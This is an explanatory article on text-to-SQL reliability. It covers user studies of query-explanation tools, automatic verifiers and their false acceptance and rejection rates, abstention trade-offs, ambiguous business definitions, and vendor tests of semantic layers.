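Ning and colleagues attribute their result mainly to the difficulty of the errors, because earlier tests of the same aids had used simpler ones. This is plausible, since their participants repaired 73% of the easy queries and only 30% of the hard ones. But difficulty can't explain why SQLucid did well, because a quarter of the tasks in its trial were "extra hard", a level that Ning and colleagues had left out.

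The designers also tested their own tool, and they had to rebuild DIY from its description because its code wasn't public. Participants in the STEPS trial watched a six-minute tutorial for STEPS, a two-minute one for DIY and a three-minute one for MISP, on the grounds that STEPS had more features. All 30 participants in the SQLucid trial said they would prefer SQLucid for their own work, but this result is suspect because they were students who had volunteered for a study at the university where the tool was built. In the researchers' favor, several of them had also worked on the trial that found no benefit, and they built STEPS partly in response to it.

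All of these tools are older than current assistants. The model behind SQLucid got about half of its first queries wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. People may well check less carefully when an assistant is wrong only once in ten or twenty questions. MISP's results also have little bearing on conversations with a current model, which can take corrections in the user's own words.

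### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

Most assistants already explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how this affects people's judgment, using general-knowledge questions rather than database queries. They gave each of 308 people eight two-choice questions from a set of 12, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, together with an assistant's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

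| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 67% | 78% |
| an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| both | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed so often with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

An explanation made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, they wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

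Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil had "yes" as its answer but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on these answers, so at least some people were reading closely enough to notice the contradictions.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a tool like STEPS. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the explanations gave reasons why an answer was right. STEPS uses fixed rules to turn the SQL into sentences, so if the query contains a wrong filter, the text does too. A language model that explains a query in its own words may describe what the user asked for instead of what the SQL does, so the explanation matches the question even though the query doesn't. Developers may still prefer the model's version because it reads better. *Insights of a Usability Study for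 KBQA Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Lewis, Mo and colleagues, 2024) studied correctable explanations for a different kind of query and found that generated text had benefits over templates.

Even an accurate explanation can leave a mistake in place. The SQLucid paper includes an imaginary user, Alice, who wants to know which airport sent the most flights to the most popular destination during the first three months of 2022. The first part of the query finds the most popular destination, and the second finds the airport with the most flights to it. Alice reads in the first part that the query keeps only records from January. She changes this to January through March, adds a step for the year 2022 and is satisfied with the new answer.

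But the second part has no date filter. It counts flights to that destination from any year, so the answer may be an airport that was busy in 2015. Perhaps Alice wanted that, though most people wouldn't read the question that way. Every sentence in the explanation is true, but none mentions the missing filter, so it is harder to notice than the wrong word "January" was. Tian and colleagues either meant Alice to overlook it or overlooked it themselves.

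Participants also rated their confidence in the final queries higher with SQLucid (6.4 out of 7) than with DIY (5.3) or MISP (3.8). The tools ranked in the same order on accuracy. But each person gave one rating per tool, not one per answer, so we can't tell whether people were less confident in the 15% of answers that were wrong.

### Checks that need no SQL

The owner can do most of what these tools do by asking the assistant for more. The evidence for each check is thin:

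| Check | Evidence from these trials |
|---|---|
| Compare the answer with a known total | None. Participants in the STEPS trial had no correct figures to compare with. |
| Look at the rows behind the answer | Eight people used SQLucid with and without this feature, with a small difference in accuracy. |
| Read a plain statement of each step and filter | People did well with it, but always with a way to edit the query too. |
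| Calculate a few sample rows by hand | Narechania and colleagues watched 12 people use DIY, without objective measures such as accuracy. |

Comparing the answer with a known total, such as the payment provider's 650, takes the least effort. But a mismatch does not show what went wrong, so the owner then has to look at the rows.

Four of the eight participants in the study had never used SQL. With the written explanation alone, 81.6% of the tasks participants finished were correct. Showing the rows at each step raised this to 83.5%, and adding SQLucid's highlighting raised it to 84.3%, which are very small gains for a study of eight people. The gain in speed was clearer. With both features, participants finished 6.4 tasks on average, up from 4.9. They also felt more confident, which may be a problem if their accuracy barely changed.

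The study didn't look at particular kinds of error. For a faulty join, the rows should matter more than these averages suggest, because joins are hard to explain in English and anyone can see that a list has the same order on it twice. Ipeirotis and Zheng note that some of DIY's users struggled with explanations of joins, and the three people who tried STEPS before SQLucid was designed had the same trouble.

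The owner can check the answer without a special tool by typing "List the orders you added up" and adding up the list. If the assistant reuses its faulty join, the list will show 100, 200, 200 and 50, with order 2 repeated. If it writes a new query that uses only `orders`, the list will add up to 650, which won't match the earlier answer.

An owner with 50,000 orders can't read through them all, but could ask the same question about one familiar customer. With the faulty join, Ana's total is 500 and Ben has no orders, so an owner who remembers selling Ben something for 300 will know that the answer is wrong. Here too, the assistant may write a different query for Ben than it wrote for everyone, so a correct answer for one customer doesn't show that the original total is right.

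A plain statement of the filters works well when the mistake is a wrong or missing condition, like Alice's January. It can fail when the mistake lies in how SQL evaluates a condition. For the January report that missed Ben's order on the last afternoon of the month, the statement would be "orders placed between January 1 and January 31", which is what the owner wanted. For the query with the missing brackets, it would be "orders from Ana or from Ben and above 150", which is ambiguous in English.

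Stored values cause similar trouble. A member of Tian and colleagues' team who knew SQLucid thoroughly worked through 100 tasks, and five failed because of misunderstandings. One task asked for French citizens, and the query searched for the citizenship "French" when the database stored it as "France". "Keep the records where citizenship is French" sounds correct, so a user can find the error only by looking at the column.

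A person who can't read SQL may have the advantage when an error involves a business rule. The shop's owner knows that refunded orders don't count as sales, and an outside SQL expert doesn't. But something has to remind the owner of the rule at the right moment. A step-by-step explanation of a query that includes refunds would contain only "In table `orders`" and "Return the sum of `amount`". It wouldn't mention refunds, because the query does nothing about them. The owner would do better to ask which orders the total leaves out, since the answer "none" may bring order 2 to mind.

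## Automatic checks before the answer is shown

The shop's owner has to think of asking which orders a total leaves out, but software can check every query after the model writes it and before anyone sees the answer. Researchers call such a check a verifier if it accepts or rejects the query without seeing a gold query, which is the reference query treated as correct.

Two rates describe how good a verifier is. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries that it lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct queries that it rejects. Neither rate is enough alone, since a verifier that rejects every query has a false acceptance rate of zero.

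### Retrying after an error message

Many assistants already ask the model for a new query automatically when the database returns an error message. This check takes little compute, but a silent error never triggers it.

In *ErrorLLM*'s test of this check, GPT-4o wrote queries for 1,534 BIRD questions and got 677 of them wrong. A method that relies on execution errors detected about 20 of the 677, or 3%, and never flagged a correct query. Retrying raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than one percentage point. *NL2SQLBench* (2026), which compares the components of text-to-SQL systems, also found that among the failures that remained after the systems had revised their queries, valid SQL with the wrong meaning greatly outnumbered queries that caused an error.

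Whether a query runs successfully doesn't help predict whether it is correct. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared possible warning signs on 800 BIRD questions using AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking that the query runs and returns rows scored 0.500.

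Having a model review every query and fix the errors it finds can lower accuracy, so software needs to identify which queries are wrong before it tries to repair any. In *ErrorLLM*'s tests, one such review prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's own queries from 55.9% to 58.2%. The same prompt lowered the accuracy of queries from OpenSearch-SQL, a stronger system, from 71.4% to 61.3%, because the reviewing model introduced errors into many queries that had been right.

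### Asking a model for a verdict

The simplest verifier is a model prompted to judge whether a query is correct, given the question and the schema. Alrashed and colleagues call this critique. They took their prompt from *TrustSQL* (2024), a benchmark for systems that are allowed to decline a question, and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro with questions from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA. The wrong queries were mistakes made by a strong text-to-SQL system. Critique rejected only 6.2% of the correct queries, but it accepted 77.5% of the wrong ones.

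NL2SQL-BUGs seems to show the opposite. Liu and colleagues asked six models for the same kind of verdict, and on average the models judged 75% of the queries correctly. Most of them were strict:

| Model giving the verdict | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (NL2SQL-BUGs) | 14.7% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (NL2SQL-BUGs) | 13.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (NL2SQL-BUGs) | 32.7% | 13.8% |
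| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google's test) | 77.5% | 6.2% |

A newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at reading SQL. Some of the wrong queries in NL2SQL-BUGs came from older, weaker systems, so they were probably easier to recognize. Prompt wording can also make a model stricter or more lenient.

Even when critique is 75% accurate, half of its warnings can be false alarms. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 270 are wrong, the error rate of the system in Google's test. At the rates NL2SQL-BUGs reports for GPT-4o, critique would stop 230 of the 270 wrong answers, but also 230 of the 730 correct ones.

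Liu and colleagues also asked the models to name the type of each error. GPT-4o identified 83% of the queries that sorted in the wrong direction. No model ever identified a wrong join type, such as an inner join where the question needed a left join, and the best score for repeated rows wrongly kept or removed was 7%. A model can reject a faulty query for the wrong reason, so these figures aren't detection rates. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for tracing wrong figures to their cause, notes that the models had to answer in a single pass without running anything. They might have done better with access to the data.

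The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. *I-Rex* (2026), which presents a tool for debugging SQL, contains the only test of a current model, and it is very small. GPT-5.4 looked for the bug in one complex query in ten separate conversations. It found the bug in three out of five conversations when the prompt stated that the query was wrong, and in one out of five when the prompt left that open. A verifier never knows in advance whether a query is wrong. This difference may partly explain why GPT-5.4 did so well in the test by Sullivan and colleagues, which contained only faulty queries.

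### Translating the query back into a question

In round-trip critique, the model translates the SQL query back into a plain-language question instead of judging the SQL directly. In a second call, it compares this question with the user's and rates the match from 1 to 5. Alrashed and colleagues accept queries that score 4 or 5.

The call that translates the SQL doesn't receive the user's question, so the model can't simply repeat what the user wanted.

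A careful translation of the query that returned 550 would be "What is the total amount of orders that have shipped, counting each order once per parcel?" This clearly differs from "What is the total value of our orders?", so the software would reject the query. A looser translation, such as "What is the total amount of orders with shipments?", omits the double counting, but the mention of shipments is still a clue that the query may be wrong.

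The method works less well when the question and the query's translation are vague in the same way. If the owner asks how much the shop has sold and the query includes refunds, the translation might be "What is the total amount of all orders?", which looks like a good match for the owner's question.

In Google's test, the round-trip check accepted 65.8% of wrong queries and rejected 15.8% of correct ones. When Alrashed and colleagues added a few sample verdicts to the prompt, the check became more lenient, accepting 71.5% of wrong queries and rejecting 12.7% of correct ones.

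### Running the query on an invented database

Synthetic execution automates testing a query on a few records with a known answer. A model uses the question and the schema to generate a tiny database and the expected answer. The software runs the query on that database and accepts it only if the result matches.

The method assumes that a model can find the answer in a handful of rows more easily than it can write correct SQL. The model can either make up an answer and then build data for which that answer is true, or make up the data and then work out the answer. Starting from the answer caught slightly more errors.

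Alrashed and colleagues point out that real data is hard to use because a company's tables may be too big to fit in a prompt, and a random sample of rows often contains nothing relevant to the question. An invented database can also include awkward cases on purpose. The query that produced the 550 will fail the check if the model includes an order that shipped in two parcels, but it will pass if every invented order has exactly one. The method doesn't guarantee that NULLs or boundary values appear, so it may also miss the guest without an account and the order placed on the afternoon of January 31.

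Synthetic execution can reject a correct query if the invented data breaks a convention of the real database. For a question about the average height of neutral superheroes, the model entered missing heights as −1, and the query included those values in the average.

By the benchmarks' labels, synthetic execution accepted 59.5% of wrong queries and rejected 16.9% of correct ones. But those labels count the rejection of a faulty gold query as a mistake. Alrashed and colleagues used the 90 rejected gold queries that they had checked by hand to correct both rates:

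| Synthetic execution | By the benchmarks' labels | After the hand check | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries accepted | 59.5% | about 41% | 32.5–49.8% |
| Correct queries rejected | 16.9% | about 4% | 1.8–8.6% |

On this evidence, the check seldom discards a good query, but it still lets through around two in five bad ones. The corrected false acceptance rate is less certain than the false rejection rate. Part of its improvement comes from cases where the verifier accepted a model's query that disagreed with a faulty gold query, and the model's query may also have been wrong.

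Comparing the 41% with the rates for critique and the round trip would be unfair, because Alrashed and colleagues corrected only synthetic execution. Correcting the other two would presumably improve their rates as well.

### Combining the three

Software can run several checks and show an answer only if all of them accept the query. This catches more errors and also rejects more correct queries:

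| Checks that must accept the query | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 77.5% | 6.2% | 8 seconds |
| Round trip | 65.8% | 15.8% | 41 seconds |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% | 51 seconds |
| Critique and synthetic execution | 46.3% | 25.0% | – |
| Round trip and synthetic execution | 40.2% | 30.5% | over 90 seconds |
| All three | 36.4% | 32.6% | – |

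Separately, the two checks reject 6.2% and 16.9% of correct queries, so together they can reject at most 23.1%, not the reported 25.0%. The single and combined rates probably come from slightly different settings, so these figures are less precise than they look.

A minute and a half is a long wait for someone who wants one number. The checks don't depend on each other, so software could run them in parallel and wait only for the slowest. The cost would stay the same, because providers charge by the token (a unit of text) and the checks would use just as many. Critique uses about 1,300 tokens, and synthetic execution uses 17,000 to 25,000.

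Alrashed and colleagues read ten wrong queries that had passed both the round trip and synthetic execution. The main faults were a missing column the user had asked for and a filter that was too broad, for instance using `OR` instead of `AND`. A test database should expose an overly broad filter, but only if it contains a row that the filter wrongly includes.

They also read ten correct queries that the two checks had rejected. Some used an unexpected method, such as taking a maximum where the gold query sorts the rows and keeps the first. Others added a harmless extra, such as a condition that skips blank values.

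### Rules and warning signs

Some checks work without a model. SQLens, the system by Gong and colleagues, collects 14 warning signs for each query. Nine come from the database and the structure of the SQL, and the other five come from a single call to a model, which answers questions such as whether the query contradicts a hint given with the question.

The table shows how six of the signs did on the queries of MAC-SQL, a text-to-SQL system that got about 600 BIRD questions wrong:

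| Warning sign | Wrong queries found | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The result is empty, or a column is all zeros or all NULL | 40 | 100% |
| One of the filters matches no rows on its own | 47 | 76% |
| A join uses columns that the schema doesn't connect | 13 | 93% |
| The query joins more tables than it needs | 61 | 62% |
| A value in the query also occurs in another column that seems to fit better | 31 | 58% |
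| A model says that the query is wrong | 47 | 65% |

The rule about unnecessary tables would catch the query that produced the 550. Outside the join, that query uses only the `amount` column of `orders`, so `orders` alone would be enough. But the rule checks only the SQL. If the owner had asked for the value of shipped orders, the query would need the join, and the rule would still flag it.

The rule about join columns can also miss errors. It accepts two columns if both refer to the same key in a third table, so it would allow the faulty join of clients to accounts on `district_id` in the banking database.

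None of the data-based rules detects a missing refund filter. The model might detect it, but only if someone has supplied the refund rule as a hint.

Each sign misses most errors, so SQLens combines them. Because it has no gold queries to show which signs are reliable, it estimates their reliability from how often they agree with each other across many queries, a technique called weak supervision. SQLens uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each query is wrong, then trains a small classifier on those probabilities.

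The combination found 45% of MAC-SQL's wrong queries, whereas a model asked for a plain yes or no found 8%. About 37% of the queries that SQLens flagged were correct. Training the classifier on gold queries instead reduced false alarms slightly, but the classifier also found fewer errors. Both results reflect the models of 2025 better than today's, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced all the queries and model verdicts.

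SQLens also uses a model to repair the faults it flags, one at a time. On queries generated with a basic prompt, this fixed 66 wrong queries and broke 16 correct ones. Without the warning signs, the same model fixed 22 and broke 21.

*PV-SQL* (2026) uses rules to find phrases in the question that imply a condition and check whether the SQL contains the matching construct. For example, a rule could require `DISTINCT` when the question asks for "different" cities. This check can confirm that `DISTINCT` is present, but not that it is in the right place.

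Cautiously written rules can also raise almost no false alarms. *ErrorLLM*'s own rules flagged none of GPT-4o's correct queries and 6.5% of its wrong ones, about twice as many as error messages revealed.

### Training a model to spot errors

*ErrorLLM*'s main detector is a small model that its developers trained on faulty queries, some of which they made by damaging correct ones in known ways. It checks for 12 types of error. Together with the rules, it found 76% of GPT-4o's 677 wrong queries. The paper's figures imply that it also flagged about 15% of the correct ones.

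That is a much better balance than any of Google's checks achieved when scored against the benchmarks' labels. But GPT-4o's mistakes were probably easier to catch than those of the stronger system in Google's test, and the detector was trained on BIRD's training questions and tested on other BIRD questions.

Richardson's results suggest that such training doesn't carry over well to a new database. Trained verifiers reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but only about 0.66 on unfamiliar ones, where GPT-4o scored 0.71 with no special training. None of the attempted fixes, which were larger models, more varied databases and examples of a strong model's reasoning, closed the gap.

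*TraceSQL* (2026) reports a similar figure for a verifier designed to let people inspect the evidence behind each verdict. The verifier calculates 67 features of the question and the query, and it scored 0.64 on BIRD databases that it hadn't seen in training. An earlier trained verifier, GradeSQL-7B, scored 0.58 on the same test.

A company with one stable database can expect better results than these figures, because it can have experts mark a few thousand past queries and train a verifier on them. The verifier would learn the company's habits, perhaps including the refund rule, if the people marking the queries know it.

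### When the checker makes the same mistake

Alrashed and colleagues run each verifier in a fresh session, without the conversation in which the model wrote the query. They argue that this prevents confirmation bias. It does stop the model from being misled by its earlier reasoning, but it doesn't help if the model misreads the question the same way again.

KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, a small test from September 2026, gives an example in Python rather than SQL. The first answer about a file of 40 orders contained a wrong row count and two wrong conclusions. It gave the average delivery time as 2.6 days, measured from the day each parcel left the warehouse, although customers waited an average of 6.1 days from the day they ordered. It also reported that deliveries were getting faster, from 3.2 days in the first week to 1.0 in the third. But most of the third week's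 orders hadn't arrived yet, so that week's average included only the quick ones.

KDnuggets pasted this answer into a clean session and asked for a check of every number. The review corrected the row count from 50 to 40 and approved both conclusions. For another file, the review replaced a reasonable conclusion about athletes' heights with one the data didn't support.

"Delivery time" can fairly mean either measure, so the 2.6 days is perhaps more of a misunderstanding than an error. The false trend is harder to excuse, especially since the review had just counted the 18 undelivered orders that caused it. Another model in the same family noticed the problem unprompted when it worked on the file without time pressure. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a review can get the arithmetic right and still fail to notice that a conclusion is false.

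In NL2SQL-BUGs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 86% of wrong queries written by other systems. In the SQLens experiments, it judged its own queries under four set-ups and rejected between 8% and 43% of the wrong ones. The prompts and the difficulty of the errors also differed, so self-review can't explain the whole gap, but Gong and colleagues do blame a tendency of models to favor their own output.

Google's figures suggest that the three checks don't fail independently. If they did, 30% of wrong queries would pass all three (0.775 × 0.658 × 0.595), but 36% passed. Critique and the round trip overlap the most in the errors they miss. Together they let through 60% of wrong queries, compared with the 51% expected if they failed independently. All three checks used the same model, but critique and the round trip both require it to understand the SQL by reading it, whereas synthetic execution runs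 the query.

Alrashed and colleagues conclude that the checks' errors are nearly independent, but they looked only at correct queries that the checks reject, not at wrong ones that get through. They write that the round trip and synthetic execution hardly ever reject the same correct query, mostly less than 1% of the time, but their table shows 4.0%, which is more than the 2.7% independence would predict.

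A checker from a different company may help. Richardson had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge queries written by GPT-4o-mini. Each scored an AUROC of about 0.77 alone, and together they reached 0.82. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.43, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together.

Research outside text-to-SQL is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more of the same mistakes, which supports using models from two companies. But it also found that accurate models share more mistakes than weak ones, so the benefit may shrink as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

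*NL2SQLBench* found that different text-to-SQL methods fail on many of the same questions. Some of those questions will have a faulty gold query, so every good system fails them.

Agreement among several attempts by one model is even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries per question and counted how many were identical, and this count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.675. It predicted correctness worst on the simpler questions, where the model often wrote the same wrong query every time.

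### Declining to answer

When a verifier rejects a query, the software can ask the model for another one or tell the user that it has no reliable answer. For a system that sometimes declines to answer, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

Take the 1,000 answers again, 270 of them wrong, and show only those that pass all three of Google's checks. With the rates of 36.4% and 32.6%, this happens:

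| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 492 | 98 | 590 |
| Declined | 238 | 172 | 410 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

Alrashed and colleagues measured a coverage of 0.592, meaning the system withholds about four answers in ten. Selective accuracy, the share of shown answers that are correct, was 0.831, up from 0.730 without checks, so about one in six shown answers is still wrong.

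Most of the declined answers were correct. A perfect verifier could have reached the same selective accuracy by declining only about 120 answers, all of them wrong.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. *TrustSQL* proposed a score for this, and Alrashed and colleagues use a version of it. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and a declined one 0, and let a wrong answer cost X. The average value per question, or utility, is then

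U = (correct answers − X × wrong answers) / (all questions)

Without a check, the 1,000 answers are worth 730 − 270X in total. With all three checks they are worth 492 − 98X. Declining is better when

492 − 98X > 730 − 270X

which simplifies to 172X > 238, or X > 1.4. The checks therefore pay once a wrong answer costs more than about 1.4 times what a correct one is worth. For the shop's owner, who might file a tax return based on the 550, that is a low bar. For someone who only wants a rough idea of last week's sales, it may be too high.

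The threshold has a simple meaning. The checks remove 238 correct answers in exchange for 172 wrong ones, and 238 divided by 172 is 1.4. Any check can be judged by the same ratio. Critique alone removes roughly 45 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so it pays from about 0.75. That makes it the better choice for moderate penalties:

| Policy | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
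| Show every answer | 0.46 | 0.19 | −0.62 | −1.97 |
| Show what passes critique | 0.47 | 0.26 | −0.37 | −1.43 |
| Show what passes all three checks | 0.39 | 0.29 | −0.01 | −0.51 |
| Decline every question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alrashed and colleagues publish the values for penalties of 1 and 2, and the rest are calculated from their coverage and accuracy figures. The researchers suggest a penalty of 10 for high-stakes work. At that level, this assistant does more harm than good even with every check in place.

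The formula deducts nothing for a declined question, but the user has waited without getting an answer and may now have to call an analyst. Deducting a tenth of the value of a correct answer for each decline would raise the threshold from 1.4 to 1.6. The counts rely on the benchmarks' labels, and some of the 238 "correct" answers probably matched a faulty gold query and should have been rejected. Correcting those labels would lower the threshold. *TrustSQL* also subtracts the penalty when a system answers a question that the database can't answer.

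A verifier that produces a score instead of a yes or no lets a company choose how many questions to leave unanswered to reduce errors. Richardson combined all the signals into such a score. GPT-4o-mini's queries were wrong 55% of the time. When the system answered only the 27% of questions on which it was most confident, 24% of the answers were wrong. At the strictest setting tested, it answered 9% of questions and got 14% of those wrong. Agreement among the model's own queries couldn't identify any group of answers with an error rate below 40%.

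Some researchers go further and choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on wrong answers. Typically, a model writes 50 queries for each question, the software groups them by result, and the share in the largest group serves as a confidence score. The software then tries different thresholds on questions with known answers and picks one that keeps wrong answers at or below, say, 10% of all questions. Declined questions count toward the total but not as wrong answers. A theorem ensures that the limit will hold on average for new questions of the same kind.

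*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 508 Spider questions. Two SQL experts judged the answers from two of the text-to-SQL models without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. The guaranteed limit was 10%, but the experts found wrong answers to 20.0% of all questions with one model and 17.2% with the other. The problem came from how the software had learned what counts as "correct", not from the theorem. It had compared results on a single database, where a flawed query can match the gold query by luck.

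Comparing results on several databases was a stricter test, but Liu, Qiao and colleagues found that it also rejected many answers that the experts accepted. Each labeling method agreed with the experts on only 74–80% of the answers on which the two experts agreed. A company that wants a limit it can rely on would need people to mark the answers used to set the threshold. It would have to repeat this work whenever its staff start asking a different kind of question, because the guarantee covers only questions like those used to set the threshold.

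## Settling what the question means before the query is written

The owner of the three-table shop asks, "How much does a customer spend on average?" The assistant writes:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.name) AS average_spend
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer = c.name;
```

Ana and Ben have spent 600 between them, so the result is 300. With `LEFT JOIN`, the query also counts Cho, so the result is 200.

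| Who counts as a customer | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| anyone who has ordered | 600 / 2 | 300 |
| anyone with an account | 600 / 3 | 200 |

The first definition suits an owner who wants to know what a buyer is worth, and the second suits one deciding how much to spend on getting people to register. The SQL is correct either way, so someone has to choose the definition, either in advance for everyone or with the person asking when the question comes up.

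Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, mention a case where a choice like this mattered. An influential study concluded that high public debt slows economic growth. It first averaged growth within each country, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. A later analysis corrected the data and counted every year equally, and growth in high-debt countries came out at 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%.

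Two definitions can also give the same result until the data changes, as both gave 300 before Cho registered. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) ran pairs of queries for two readings of the same question before and after swapping two values in one column of the database. In 424 of 1,206 pairs, the results matched before the swap and differed after it.

### Whether models mention the choice

An assistant could at least say that it had to choose between definitions. To test whether models do this, Xu, Lin and Ma wrote 204 sets of three requests that were the same except for how they handled the definition. Two requests each spelled out a different definition, and the third left the choice open. The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to add SQL for other readings.

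The models could usually compute either definition when the request specified it, but they often gave only one answer when it didn't. In sets where a model got both specific requests right, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both answers to the ambiguous request 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. An assistant whose prompt doesn't ask for its assumptions would presumably do worse.

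Ties were the hardest ambiguity for the models. In the 22 sets where the open choice was whether to return every tied row, no model gave both answers more than once. So if Ana and Ben are tied, an owner who asks who has spent the most will probably still see only one of them.

Benchmarks don't reward models for pointing out such choices, because they accept only one answer. Xu, Lin and Ma found that one in ten of BIRD's development questions has a different answer under another reading. One such question is how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The gold query counts an account once per transaction and returns 2,260, while counting each account only once gives 55. Xu, Lin and Ma treat the question as ambiguous, but it is about the number of accounts, so the gold query looks more like a mistake.

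### A semantic layer

A semantic layer is a maintained set of definitions of business measures and permitted joins, from which software builds queries. Kovi (2026), in *When Valid SQL Was Still the Wrong Answer*, shows a definition from a small personal project. The shop's definition of sales could follow the same pattern:

```yaml
measure: sales
definition: sum of amount
table: orders
date_column: placed_at
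required_filters:
  - status <> 'refunded'
group_by: customer, month
clarify_if_missing: date range
```

Someone who knows the business writes this once. When the owner asks, "How much did we sell in January?", the model only has to choose the measure `sales` and the month of January 2026. An ordinary program, called a compiler, then writes the SQL:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS sales
FROM orders
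WHERE status <> 'refunded'
  AND placed_at >= '2026-01-01'
  AND placed_at < '2026-02-01';
```

The result is 400, from orders 1 and 3. The definition excludes the refund, and the compiler gets the last day of the month right because it writes every date range the same way.

If the owner asks for January's profit, the compiler finds no measure with that name and returns an error. A model given only the schema might have summed `net_amount` and labeled the total "profit".

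A weaker form puts the definitions in a document that the software adds to the model's prompt. The model still writes the SQL, and nothing forces it to follow the document. Kovi's prototype falls between the two. The model writes the query, and a program checks it for approved joins and required filters before running it. Kovi found that this made answers more reliable but gives no measurements.

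### What the vendors' tests show

Most of the comparisons come from companies that sell semantic layers. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, of Cube, tested the weaker form in the experiment in which models added up daily stock counts. They gave each model the schema, either alone or with a document of about 9,000 characters that defined measures and explained quirks of the data:

| Model | Schema only | With the document |
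|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

One of the 100 questions was dropped because its gold query needed too much memory. The gain is too large to be chance, and the document helped more than switching models did. But Rumiantsau and Fokeev deliberately included questions that depend on such quirks. They say only that the analyst who wrote the document had not seen the questions "in their final form", so the analyst may have seen drafts. A company's document will probably anticipate fewer of its users' questions.

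Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. Many of these involved percentiles, rankings or other calculations that the document didn't define. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, whose company works in this field, also mention an internal experiment in which an agent that used tools and had equivalent definitions did no better than a model with only the schema.

dbt Labs sells a layer with a compiler. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, ran 11 questions about an insurance database 20 times each. The layer couldn't express the joins that three of the questions needed, so they had a language model design three extra tables that combined existing ones, and ran the test again:

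| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes SQL, original tables | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Semantic layer, original tables | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Model writes SQL, extra tables | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer, extra tables | 98.2% | 100% |

On the original tables, the layer scored 100% on eight questions and zero on the other three. The best argument for a layer is that, according to Ganz and Perigaud, it fails with an error message, whereas a model that writes SQL tends to return a believable but wrong number.

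The table also shows that much of the improvement came from the extra database tables, which helped the models write correct SQL even without the semantic layer. For Sonnet, the extra tables added 25.5 points and the layer another 8.2. The extra tables were designed to answer these 11 questions, so they would help less with a question nobody had planned for. The test may also be too easy to distinguish between good products. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that a rival vendor's system answered correctly in all 220 runs without hand-written definitions.

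Other tests used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things and describes the possible links in a formal vocabulary called an ontology. In the best-known test, by data.world, which VentureBeat describes as a "semantic data vendor", GPT-4's accuracy on questions about an insurance company rose from 16% with SQL to 54% with a graph. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) reports an even larger advantage in its own test, 100% against 57%. But it also cites a study of smaller models in which SQL did better, 30% to 17%. Accuracy in its own test fell to 10% when the model received a more abstract description of the graph, so the description may matter more than the graph.

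There is less evidence from people who don't sell such layers. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2024 test on Bayer's drug-safety data, which they describe as independent. GPT-4 answered 8.3% of 60 questions correctly with the schema alone and 78.3% with a document about the business. In Liao and colleagues' test of long company queries, giving Claude Code the relevant rules raised its score by only about 14 points. Definitions seem to help most when the SQL is fairly easy.

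### Prepared views at Baidu

Baidu's CoeusBI combines tables in advance into views, which are saved queries that other queries can search as if they were tables. In one of Baidu's business lines, the views reduced the share of gold queries that needed a join from 90.8% to 25.7%.

Lian and colleagues also gave the views to DIN-SQL, an older text-to-SQL system. Its accuracy on that business line rose from 6.0% to 23.5%, though most of its answers were still wrong. On BIRD it rose only from 61.7% to 63.4%.

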